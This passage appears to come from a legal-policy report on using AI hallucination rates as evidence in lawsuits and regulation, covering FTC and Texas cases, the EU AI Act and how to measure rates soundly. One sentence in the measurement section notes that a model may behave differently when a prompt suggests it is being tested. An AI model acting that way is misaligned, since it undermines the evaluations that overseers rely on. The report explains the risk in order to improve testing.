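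This reply is convincing about testing but less so about publishing. A vendor can test its tool carefully, fix what it finds and keep the rate to itself. A plaintiff could obtain the results in a lawsuit, but customers choosing between products would never see them. Congress addressed a similar problem in medicine in 2005 by creating a privilege for certain safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organizations. Copying that approach for AI might produce more candid reporting, but it would keep the reports from both customers and people in the landlord's position.

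### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707, the best-known attempt to write a federal evidence rule for AI, would not decide whether the landlord can use the Stanford audit. It concerns AI output offered as if it were an expert's opinion, without a human expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The audit is a study of AI by human researchers, so Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on it. The proposal also would not cover the tool's answer about late notice, because the landlord offers that answer to show what the tool told the lawyer, not as a correct account of the law.

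Rates that depend on AI graders may be an exception. If a party offered a language model's verdicts on 10,000 legal answers without calling an expert, the other side could argue that they were a substitute for expert opinion.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The committee reported that the comments were mixed and that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 it decided not to move forward for the time being and revised the draft to ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system works. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee took up AI evidence again in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI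 Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

If the revised draft took effect, published error rates would gain another use. The committee's draft note says that "objective studies indicating a low rate of error" could, in unusual cases, replace an expert. It would also have judges consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. A party relying on a tool's output would therefore have trouble if the vendor had refused to let outsiders test it.

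Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay, which currently covers only statements by people, to statements by AI. According to Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, he thinks the existing rules mostly work, but that nothing clearly stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin's change wouldn't stop the landlord from presenting the tool's false answer, because the landlord isn't offering it as true.

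### The same study in an English court

In England, most of these disputes would be about how much weight the study deserves. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the general ban on hearsay in civil cases. A judge normally hears a negligence claim without a jury, so there is less need to exclude a misleading percentage. English civil courts have no direct equivalent of the *Daubert* hearing. In *O'Brien v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2005), the House of Lords held that a judge considering evidence of other incidents should first decide whether it is relevant, and then whether its value justifies the extra time, cost and complication.

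The landlord could therefore put the audit before an English judge fairly easily, even as evidence of the actual rate, but the judge could give it very little weight because the tools have changed. Calling an expert on the statistics would be harder, because the landlord would need the court's permission and the court must limit expert evidence to what is reasonably required to resolve the case.

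## What do regulators and statutes require of accuracy claims?

A regulator can act against a misleading accuracy figure before a false output hurts anyone. In the United States, regulators do this mainly under laws against deceptive advertising, which require a company to have evidence for its claims. The European Union also regulates accuracy directly, and its new product liability rules affect how an injured person can use a published rate.

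### Fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data, and the state's investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate". Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024.

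The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. That is the same number, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. A hospital would have needed the company's definitions to know how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one and whether Pieces was counting sentences, summaries or patients.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive how it looked for these errors. It selected clinical summaries at random, and a second AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries. If the physician saw only those, the method would miss every error that the second system missed:

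measured rate = true rate × share of severe hallucinations that the AI flags

If the AI flags half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured rate, and if it flags a tenth, the true rate is ten times the measured rate. The company could estimate the share the AI flags by having physicians also read a random sample of the unflagged summaries, but it didn't describe doing this. Even with a perfect grader, supporting a rate this low takes about 300,000 outputs with no severe hallucinations.

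The study of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the Pieces figure, since its results imply serious hallucinations in about 0.65% of sentences, or 650 per 100,000. They tested a different system and used a different definition, so their result doesn't show that the figure was false. But a company that reports a rate hundreds of times lower should expect people to ask how it arrived at that rate.

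Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its hallucination rate is accurate. The company complained in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* that the state's press release had misrepresented the settlement. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The lack of a standard makes it harder for Texas to prove the rate wrong, but it also makes the rate less useful to a hospital that doesn't know how Pieces defines a hallucination.

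Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Healthcare Dive adds that the disclosure must cover how Pieces calculated any metric it advertises. Pieces must also tell customers about "known or reasonably knowable" risks, including injuries that inaccurate outputs could cause. The agreement lasts five years and carries no financial penalty.

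Texas had accused Pieces of deception, and the settlement contains no finding on whether Pieces should have foreseen that a false summary would injure a patient. The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* requires the parties to put in writing and file with a district court for approval. Under Texas law, such an assurance isn't an admission of a violation. Texas didn't give its own estimate of the hallucination rate in its announcement.

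The required disclosures could still matter in a later lawsuit. Once Pieces has told a hospital in writing that a certain kind of false summary could injure someone, neither can easily deny knowing about the risk.

### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, set out in *Pfizer* (1972), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If an advertisement implies a particular kind of support, such as a test, the company must have that support.

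The FTC can therefore win a case without knowing a product's true error rate. Suppose a vendor advertises that its research tool is 99% accurate without having tested it, and a later test shows 99.2% accuracy. The vendor would still have lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim.

The FTC doesn't need an injured customer either. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the agency must show that a material claim was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, but not that it misled any particular person. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the Texas attorney general claims a broader power to pursue a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or ever saw it. On that reading, a forgotten web page with an old accuracy figure could be enough for a case. The landlord, by contrast, has to prove a loss and connect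 it to the vendor's conduct.

### How 98.3% became 53.2%

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model inside the detector came from students in Norway, who had built it for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online:

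| Text tested | What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share identified as AI-written | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first result to people who mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. It never tested the detector on that kind of text. The students' 98.3% may have been accurate for academic abstracts, but Workado used it for a different task that included text from additional AI models, even though the same source had results closer to its customers' needs.

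The 53% figure also tends to lose its context. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, its head of consumer protection stated that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true of AI-written text, but a coin would also wrongly flag half of the text that people had written. If the bottom two results came from one test with equal numbers of both kinds, the model correctly recognized about 95.8% of the human texts:

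(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

The 95.8% would matter most to a student afraid of a false accusation and the 53.2% to an editor trying to catch AI-written articles, but neither result supports a claim of 98% accuracy on everyday writing.

The FTC also applied a rate from one setting to another when it inferred from the students' tests that Workado's detector was "likely accurate around half the time" on non-academic AI-written text. This inference was much safer than Workado's, because Workado had not changed the model and the students had at least tested non-academic text. Some uncertainty was also acceptable because Workado was responsible for having evidence for its accuracy claim. A plaintiff who wanted to prove how often the detector had failed Workado's customers would probably need a new test on the kind of text those customers checked.

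The FTC's final order against Workado, approved 3–0 in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", so a test has to be recent enough and match what the company is advertising. Workado must also describe its evidence on the relevant web page within a day of making a claim.

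It is still unclear how much testing is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested. Workado's case doesn't settle the question because it ended in a consent order, and CyberScoop reports that the company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

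The landlord's vendor could easily make the same mistake. If it builds its research tool on an OpenAI model and advertises OpenAI's hallucination rate as the tool's own, it needs evidence that the rate still holds with the database, search system and instructions it has added. A vendor that makes a claim like LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" citations would also need evidence for whatever a reasonable lawyer would take the claim to mean.

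Besides Workado, Sayyed (2026) mentions the FTC's actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv Technologies. The DoNotPay case is the closest to the landlord's situation, since the company advertised a "robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC, never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. IntelliVision claimed its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service. That case was about whether the service did what the firms claimed at all, so it adds little on accuracy figures.

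### The FTC's 2026 proposal on hallucinations

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement mainly targets companies that steer their models toward undisclosed ideological goals, but it also addresses hallucinations. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC holds that hallucinations caused by technological limits don't in themselves raise concerns under Section 5, but that misrepresenting how likely or frequent they are may.

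Under this approach, a vendor doesn't violate Section 5 simply by selling a tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers, but advertising a 1% rate for that tool could be a violation. A vendor that publishes no rate avoids making an explicit claim that the FTC could check, which adds to the worry that the law discourages companies from publishing their results. This worry is somewhat reduced because a vendor that calls its tool "reliable" or "trusted" may still be making an accuracy claim.

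In the landlord's case, a vendor might cite the proposal to argue that hallucinations are a technical limitation rather than misconduct. That wouldn't help it on foreseeability, because if hallucinations are a known limitation, a reasonable vendor would expect them. The proposal interprets the law on deception and doesn't decide what precautions a careful company would take.

Part of the FTC's proposal could help a plaintiff. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the FTC's statement that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without independently checking them. Benchmarks don't measure how often users check outputs. The figure would be much less persuasive as evidence about lawyers than about ordinary chatbot users.

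The FTC also says a disclosure buried in the terms of service is not enough to correct a misleading impression. It made this point about hidden objectives, but a similar argument applies to a vendor that advertises near-perfect accuracy and puts "can make mistakes" in small print.

The landlord can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many state consumer laws allow private lawsuits, but often only by someone who bought the product or relied on the advertisement, and the landlord did neither.

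### What the EU's AI Act makes companies declare

The EU's AI Act places its main accuracy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but generally not research tools for private lawyers. The landlord's vendor could therefore face these duties if it sold the same product to courts.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behavior. If the instructions tell judges to read every cited case, the provider should still consider what happens when a busy judge doesn't. Published sanctions rulings would be better evidence of that behavior than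 any hallucination rate, but a rate would help the provider estimate how many false answers such a judge would rely on.

Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life and the provider to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy that the provider has tested and users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

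Suppose the provider declares a 5% hallucination rate, measured on well-known Supreme Court cases, but knows that the rate rises to 20% on recent local decisions. These rules would require it to disclose that the tool is less accurate on those decisions, because the 5% could be a correct test result and still mislead a housing court judge about the tool's accuracy in local cases.

The Act doesn't define a hallucination rate or set a maximum. A provider could report errors per claim, which usually gives a lower figure than errors per answer, if it could defend that metric as appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Once the EU has published a harmonized standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards.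 Their drafts included one on accuracy and robustness.

Partly because of that delay, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. Under the amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as the tool for judges, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A court hearing a claim about an answer from September 2026 therefore couldn't find that the vendor had broken Article 15.

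Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. If a developer warned in this documentation that its model often misreports long judgments, the landlord could use that warning to show what the vendor knew.

### An injured patient and the new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like the landlord's, so a hospital example better shows how a published rate might matter.

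Suppose a hospital in the EU uses an AI tool to summarize medical records. One summary wrongly states that a patient is not allergic to penicillin, a doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient nearly dies. The manufacturer had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries. A later study of a similar tool found one in 500.

The patient must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The advertised rate helps the patient on both points because it raises the level of safety people are entitled to expect and makes it more foreseeable that a doctor will trust the summary without rereading the whole record.

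The strongest support for using a failure rate to prove a defect comes from *Boston Scientific* (2015), decided under the old directive. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators had a potential defect, a national court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the particular patient's device was faulty. All copies of one software version resemble a production series, so evidence that the version makes dangerous errors unusually often might be enough to prove a defect. But the ruling concerned devices on which patients' lives depended. A pacemaker's failure rate can also be compared with a normal one, whereas nobody has established a normal hallucination rate for clinical summaries.

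The manufacturer might also object that a false sentence is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The patient would reply that the product here is the software, which the hospital bought to summarize records correctly. The patient's argument seems better, but the court hasn't yet decided how *Krone* applies to AI output.

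The directive also lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, if the patient presents enough to make the claim plausible. The study of the similar tool would help show plausibility even if it couldn't prove the rate for this one. The manufacturer might then have to produce its own tests, its definition of "severe" and its records of earlier complaints. This could be a large change in European countries where litigants have had little access to an opponent's documents.

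The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, if a provider failed to meet its accuracy duties, its product could therefore be presumed defective in an injury claim. A published rate far worse than the one in the instructions, for example, would help show the violation.

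Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If the patient would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its causal link to the injury, even after disclosure, the patient need only show that the defect or the link is likely. A high hallucination rate for the same version would support the claim that a defect is likely, but the patient has better evidence of the causal link, because anyone can compare the summary with the allergy in the record. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

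A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so it doesn't matter whether the company had read the research. A study published before the injury that found the same kind of error in similar tools would make this defense very difficult. For software, knowledge that emerges after release can also count for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. EU countries may exclude this defense.

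The directive's presumptions don't apply to ordinary negligence claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In the EU, the landlord would therefore depend mostly on national law.

### A duty to look ahead and a finding about the past

The AI Act and negligence law both refer to what is reasonably foreseeable, but for different purposes. Article 9 requires a provider to look for risks before anyone is hurt, then test for and reduce them. In a negligence case, a court must decide whether a particular defendant should have acted differently, and whether failing to do so caused a particular loss.

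The first kind of decision can reasonably rest on weaker numbers because investigating a risk is usually cheap. Suppose studies of older tools suggest a 20% chance that a new one has a fault that would cost its users $1 million a year. The expected loss is:

0.20 × $1,000,000 = $200,000 a year

A $2,500 test would be worth requiring if it could prevent even 2% of that loss, although the tool probably doesn't have the fault. A plaintiff who had to prove the fault with only the same studies would lose, because a 20% probability is well below the 50% threshold for "more likely than not."

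A regulator can also correct a mistake more easily. If the test finds nothing, the provider has lost $2,500 and can record the result. If a court orders the vendor to pay for an error that its tool didn't make, the vendor may lose far more, and the judgment will usually be final.

This reasoning doesn't apply to everything regulators do. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, a regulator would have to establish what the provider did or failed to do. The FTC's case against Workado also concerned past conduct, but the agency needed to show only that the company had lacked evidence for a claim, which is much easier than showing that an error injured someone.

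Plaintiffs will probably try to use companies' regulatory records in court. If the vendor's risk assessment listed reversed holdings as a reasonably foreseeable risk before the landlord's lawyer used the tool, the vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a reversed holding. The vendor might reply that it listed hundreds of risks because the regulations required it to consider everything, so the entry shows only that somebody thought of the possibility. That reply would be fairly convincing if the assessment rated the risk as remote and gave reasons, but much less so if the vendor had measured a high rate of reversed holdings and released the tool without trying to lower it.

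## What measurement standard would make a rate fit to rely on?

There doesn't seem to be an official standard for measuring hallucination rates, but governments and researchers have published a good deal of advice on testing language models. The main U.S. document is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, with comments due by March 31. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

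The network wrote its guide for people who run tests. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is what a court most needs, or how to test a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate partly measures such a tendency, because it depends on how readily a model guesses.

Still, most of what a court or regulator should ask for can be assembled from this advice and from the failures in the earlier cases. A study should have:

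1. a written definition of a hallucination, with grades of severity
2. a stated population of uses, and a sample drawn from it
3. a named, dated and archived version of the product, with its settings
4. a separate count of abstentions
5. questions fixed in advance and kept out of training data
6. graders whose own error rates someone has measured
7. a tester who is independent of the vendor
8. released data, or a confidential audit of the data

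### What counts as an error, and how bad it is

Without a written definition, two people can cite the same number and mean different things by it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts that are contested or have no clear definition. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper, corrected for chance, was only about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

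Bean and colleagues advise researchers to state what a definition excludes and to measure its parts separately. For a legal research tool, that would mean separate counts of invented cases, reversed holdings, other false statements of law and irrelevant citations. The landlord could then cite the rate of reversed holdings directly. The vendor would also benefit if most of its errors were wrong references in correct answers.

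Severity can change which tool looks safer. Suppose one tool errs in 10% of its answers and a tenth of those errors are serious, while another errs in 4% and half are serious. The second tool has the lower hallucination rate but twice as many serious errors, 2% of answers compared with 1%. For this reason, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity. Severity grades should describe consequences, such as whether a lawyer who relied on the answer would give a client wrong advice, because the word "severe" alone leaves too much to the grader's judgment.

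### Whose questions?

A rate can be correct and still describe questions that users don't ask the product. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 27.0% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. One benchmark they cite reuses questions from a math exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

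A vendor can avoid this problem by drawing questions at random from its usage logs. Outside researchers usually can't, but they can report a rate for each type of question so that others can reweight the results.

A model's accuracy on a test's own questions can also differ from its accuracy on similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST compared 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set of similar questions. An expert could therefore be sure that one tool made fewer errors in a study, but unsure that it would make fewer on the next 200 questions of the same kind. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so results on bar exam questions can't provide a rate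 for the landlord's lawyer.

A measured rate also depends on how testers phrase the questions. The network describes how testers adjust their prompts to bring out a model's best performance. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but the resulting rate is a best case for ordinary users, who don't rewrite a question several times before asking it. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Using questions from real users reduces both problems.

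### The version and the settings

A vendor can dismiss almost any study if nobody knows exactly what the researchers tested. The network advises testers to record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, the prompts and the scoring rules, and to keep full logs of the answers and the grading. For an online product, only the vendor can archive the whole system. If it does, an expert can later put the landlord's question to the version the lawyer used.

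The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering it just to get steadier results, because this can change the error rate itself. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions with an average two-thirds chance of being right. With the randomness turned off, it gets three quarters of them right. A vendor that tested it this way would report a 25% error rate for a product that gave users wrong answers 33% of the time.

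Testers should count abstentions separately, as in the firearms studies, so that each side can calculate the rate that fits its question. They should also distinguish refusals from incomplete answers.

### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose a tool hallucinates in 5% of its answers, and the vendor runs 20 tests of 100 questions each. The chance that at least one test shows a rate of 1% or less is about 53%. If the vendor publishes only that test, it will have reported the test's results accurately, but the published rate will be at most a fifth of the true rate. Preregistration prevents this by committing the tester to a plan before seeing any results.

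A similar problem arises when testers adjust a system's instructions until it does well on a set of questions, then report the score on those same questions. The network calls this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in such work and recommends setting aside separate questions for the final test.

The questions also have to stay out of the model's training data, and public registration makes that harder. A developer could now train on the questions the Stanford researchers registered openly, for example. A tester could instead deposit the questions with a third party, or publish a digital fingerprint of them that would later reveal any change. A vendor that samples from new usage logs can register the sampling rule, since the questions don't exist yet.

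### How many answers are enough?

If a tool's true hallucination rate is p, and its errors are independent, the chance that n answers in a row contain no hallucination is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that remains plausible after a perfect result, set this equal to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, which gives the earlier figures of 300 clean answers for a rate below 1% and 300,000 for one below 1 in 100,000. The test needs more answers if it turns up any errors:

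| Hallucinations found | Upper bound on the rate | Answers needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |

Having people grade 300,000 answers to support a claimed hallucination rate of one in 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, at five minutes an answer and $100 an hour. Disproving the claim would cost far less. Grading 1,000 random answers would cost about $8,300, and if the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of finding two or more hallucinations among them would be about one in 20,000. A regulator that found two could therefore be fairly confident that the claim was false.

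When a test does find errors, Miller recommends publishing the standard error beside the score, along with the number of questions. For a simple hallucination rate r, the standard error is:

√(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The effort involved is a poor reason to leave them out, since *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations and calls every routine in it "decades old".

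The simple formula assumes that each question provides new information. That assumption fails if many questions concern the same document, because a model that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the test measured the average score only about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would.

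A legal test could have the same weakness. Suppose researchers ask 20 questions about each of 50 judgments and find hallucinations in 17% of the 1,000 answers. The simple formula gives an interval of 15% to 19%. But if the tool always gets all 20 questions about a judgment either right or wrong, the researchers effectively have only 50 observations, and the interval is about 7% to 27%. The correct width will usually be somewhere between these extremes, and the researchers can estimate it from their own data.

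Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar limit. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Likewise, 300 answers without a hallucination don't support a rate below 1% if they came from ten questions asked 30 times each.

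Repeated runs are still worth having because they show whether a tool fails on the same questions every time. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, point out that developers can target a fix at a fixed set of failures but not at unpredictable ones. This could matter when a court considers breach. A vendor whose tool always misreports the same 50 judgments could find and correct them, so it would have less excuse for leaving them uncorrected.

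### The grader's mistakes

Many studies now use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes can change the rate considerably. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and a tool hallucinates in 150 of 1,000 answers. On average, the grader flags 127.5 of the hallucinations and 42.5 of the 850 sound answers. The observed rate is therefore 17%, although the true rate is 15%. To work backward from the observed rate, one can use:

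corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 15%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They measure accuracy rather than hallucination, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. An expert who took the sensitivity and specificity from such a paper without swapping them would get 2.5% in this example instead of 15%.

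The correction also shows when a grader is unsuitable. If the observed rate is 1%, the formula gives a corrected rate of −5%, which is impossible. This grader should flag about 5% of the answers from a perfect tool, so an observed rate of 1% suggests that its measured specificity doesn't apply to these answers. Even if the specificity did apply, the grader would flag about 58 of 1,000 answers from a tool with a true rate of 1%, and roughly 50 of those flags would be false alarms.

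When hallucination rates are low, it is better to have people check the answers that the grader flags. Suppose the same grader examines 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain hallucinations. It flags about 580, and people confirm hallucinations in 85 of them. They then read a random 500 of the 9,420 unflagged answers and find no hallucinations. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.6% of the unflagged answers, or about 57, could still contain hallucinations. The hallucination rate for the whole sample is then between 0.85% and 1.4%. Reading these 1,080 answers costs $9,000, compared with about $83,000 for all 10,000. Pieces described having people check the flagged answers but did not mention sampling the unflagged ones.

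The interval should also include uncertainty about the grader. If people measured the grader's sensitivity on 100 hallucinated answers and its specificity on 100 sound ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 8% to 20% for the tool with the observed rate of 17%. Ignoring the grader's errors would give 15% to 19%, which is much too narrow and centered on the wrong number. Testing a million answers instead of 1,000 would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Having people grade another 400 sound answers would cost roughly $3,300 and narrow the interval to about 11% to 19%.

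*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is unstable when the grader is weak. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7, the formula divides by 0.3, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. The paper also notes that reusing the same sensitivity and specificity for another model assumes that the grader performs equally well on both. That may be false if the newer model's mistakes are subtler.

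All of this treats the human grades as correct, but lawyers can make mistakes or disagree. Mik argues that less competent users detect fewer hallucinations, so a study that relies on inexperienced graders may report a rate that is too low. A legal study should use lawyers who know the field, have at least two of them grade a sample independently, and report separately the questions on which competent lawyers could disagree.

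Testers could avoid these difficulties by checking only for invented citations, which a program can detect, but that would leave out the landlord's problem entirely. The network warns that automation can push testers toward whatever is easiest for a machine to score.

### A model from face recognition

Vendors can choose what to test, when to stop and whether to publish, so a rate is more credible if someone else makes those decisions. NIST already runs independent tests of face recognition software. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), testing runs continuously, and in its main programs a developer can submit a new algorithm every four months. In a 2019 report on these tests, NIST said it withheld most of the test images, so developers couldn't train on them. Biometric Update reports that developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to one of the tests.

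NIST's face recognition tests also offer a way to handle abstentions. The software can wrongly match two strangers or wrongly reject the right person, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. NIST sets every algorithm to the same rate of false matches, by default one in a million, and compares how often each rejects the right person. A legal benchmark could likewise set every tool to decline 10% of the questions and compare their hallucination rates. This would have prevented Ask Practical Law AI from matching Lexis+ AI's overall rate in the Stanford audit by giving so many incomplete answers.

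The FTC used NIST's results against a vendor in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. To counter IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate on the market, the FTC pointed out that none of the algorithms the company had submitted to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023 was among the 100 best by one measure as of December 2023. The FTC didn't need to run its own test or argue about definitions, because the company had taken part in a public test.

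NIST's photo-matching tests would be difficult to copy for legal research, because legal answers are much harder to grade than photo matches and can go out of date. A company can also submit one version of its product for testing and sell another. Participation in NIST's tests is voluntary. Vals AI let companies withdraw after seeing their scores, but another tester could at least forbid that.

NIST has started a broader program that might eventually help. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes secret test data, a neutral host, and public results that name each model and include measures of uncertainty. The program began in July 2026 with results from a single model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and video. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* mentions plans for language tasks and invites outsiders to supply data, so a group of law schools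 or courts could offer unpublished research questions. Even then, a vendor's lawyer would certainly quote NIST's caution that results on its tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks".

Independence is less important if outsiders can inspect the questions, answers and grades. Full records also let others measure things the researchers didn't, such as how often a tool reversed a holding. If the records can't be published because of client confidentiality or because the questions must stay secret, an auditor could examine them privately and report whether they support the rate. Texas gave Pieces a similar choice between disclosure and an outside audit.

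### An audit and an advertisement

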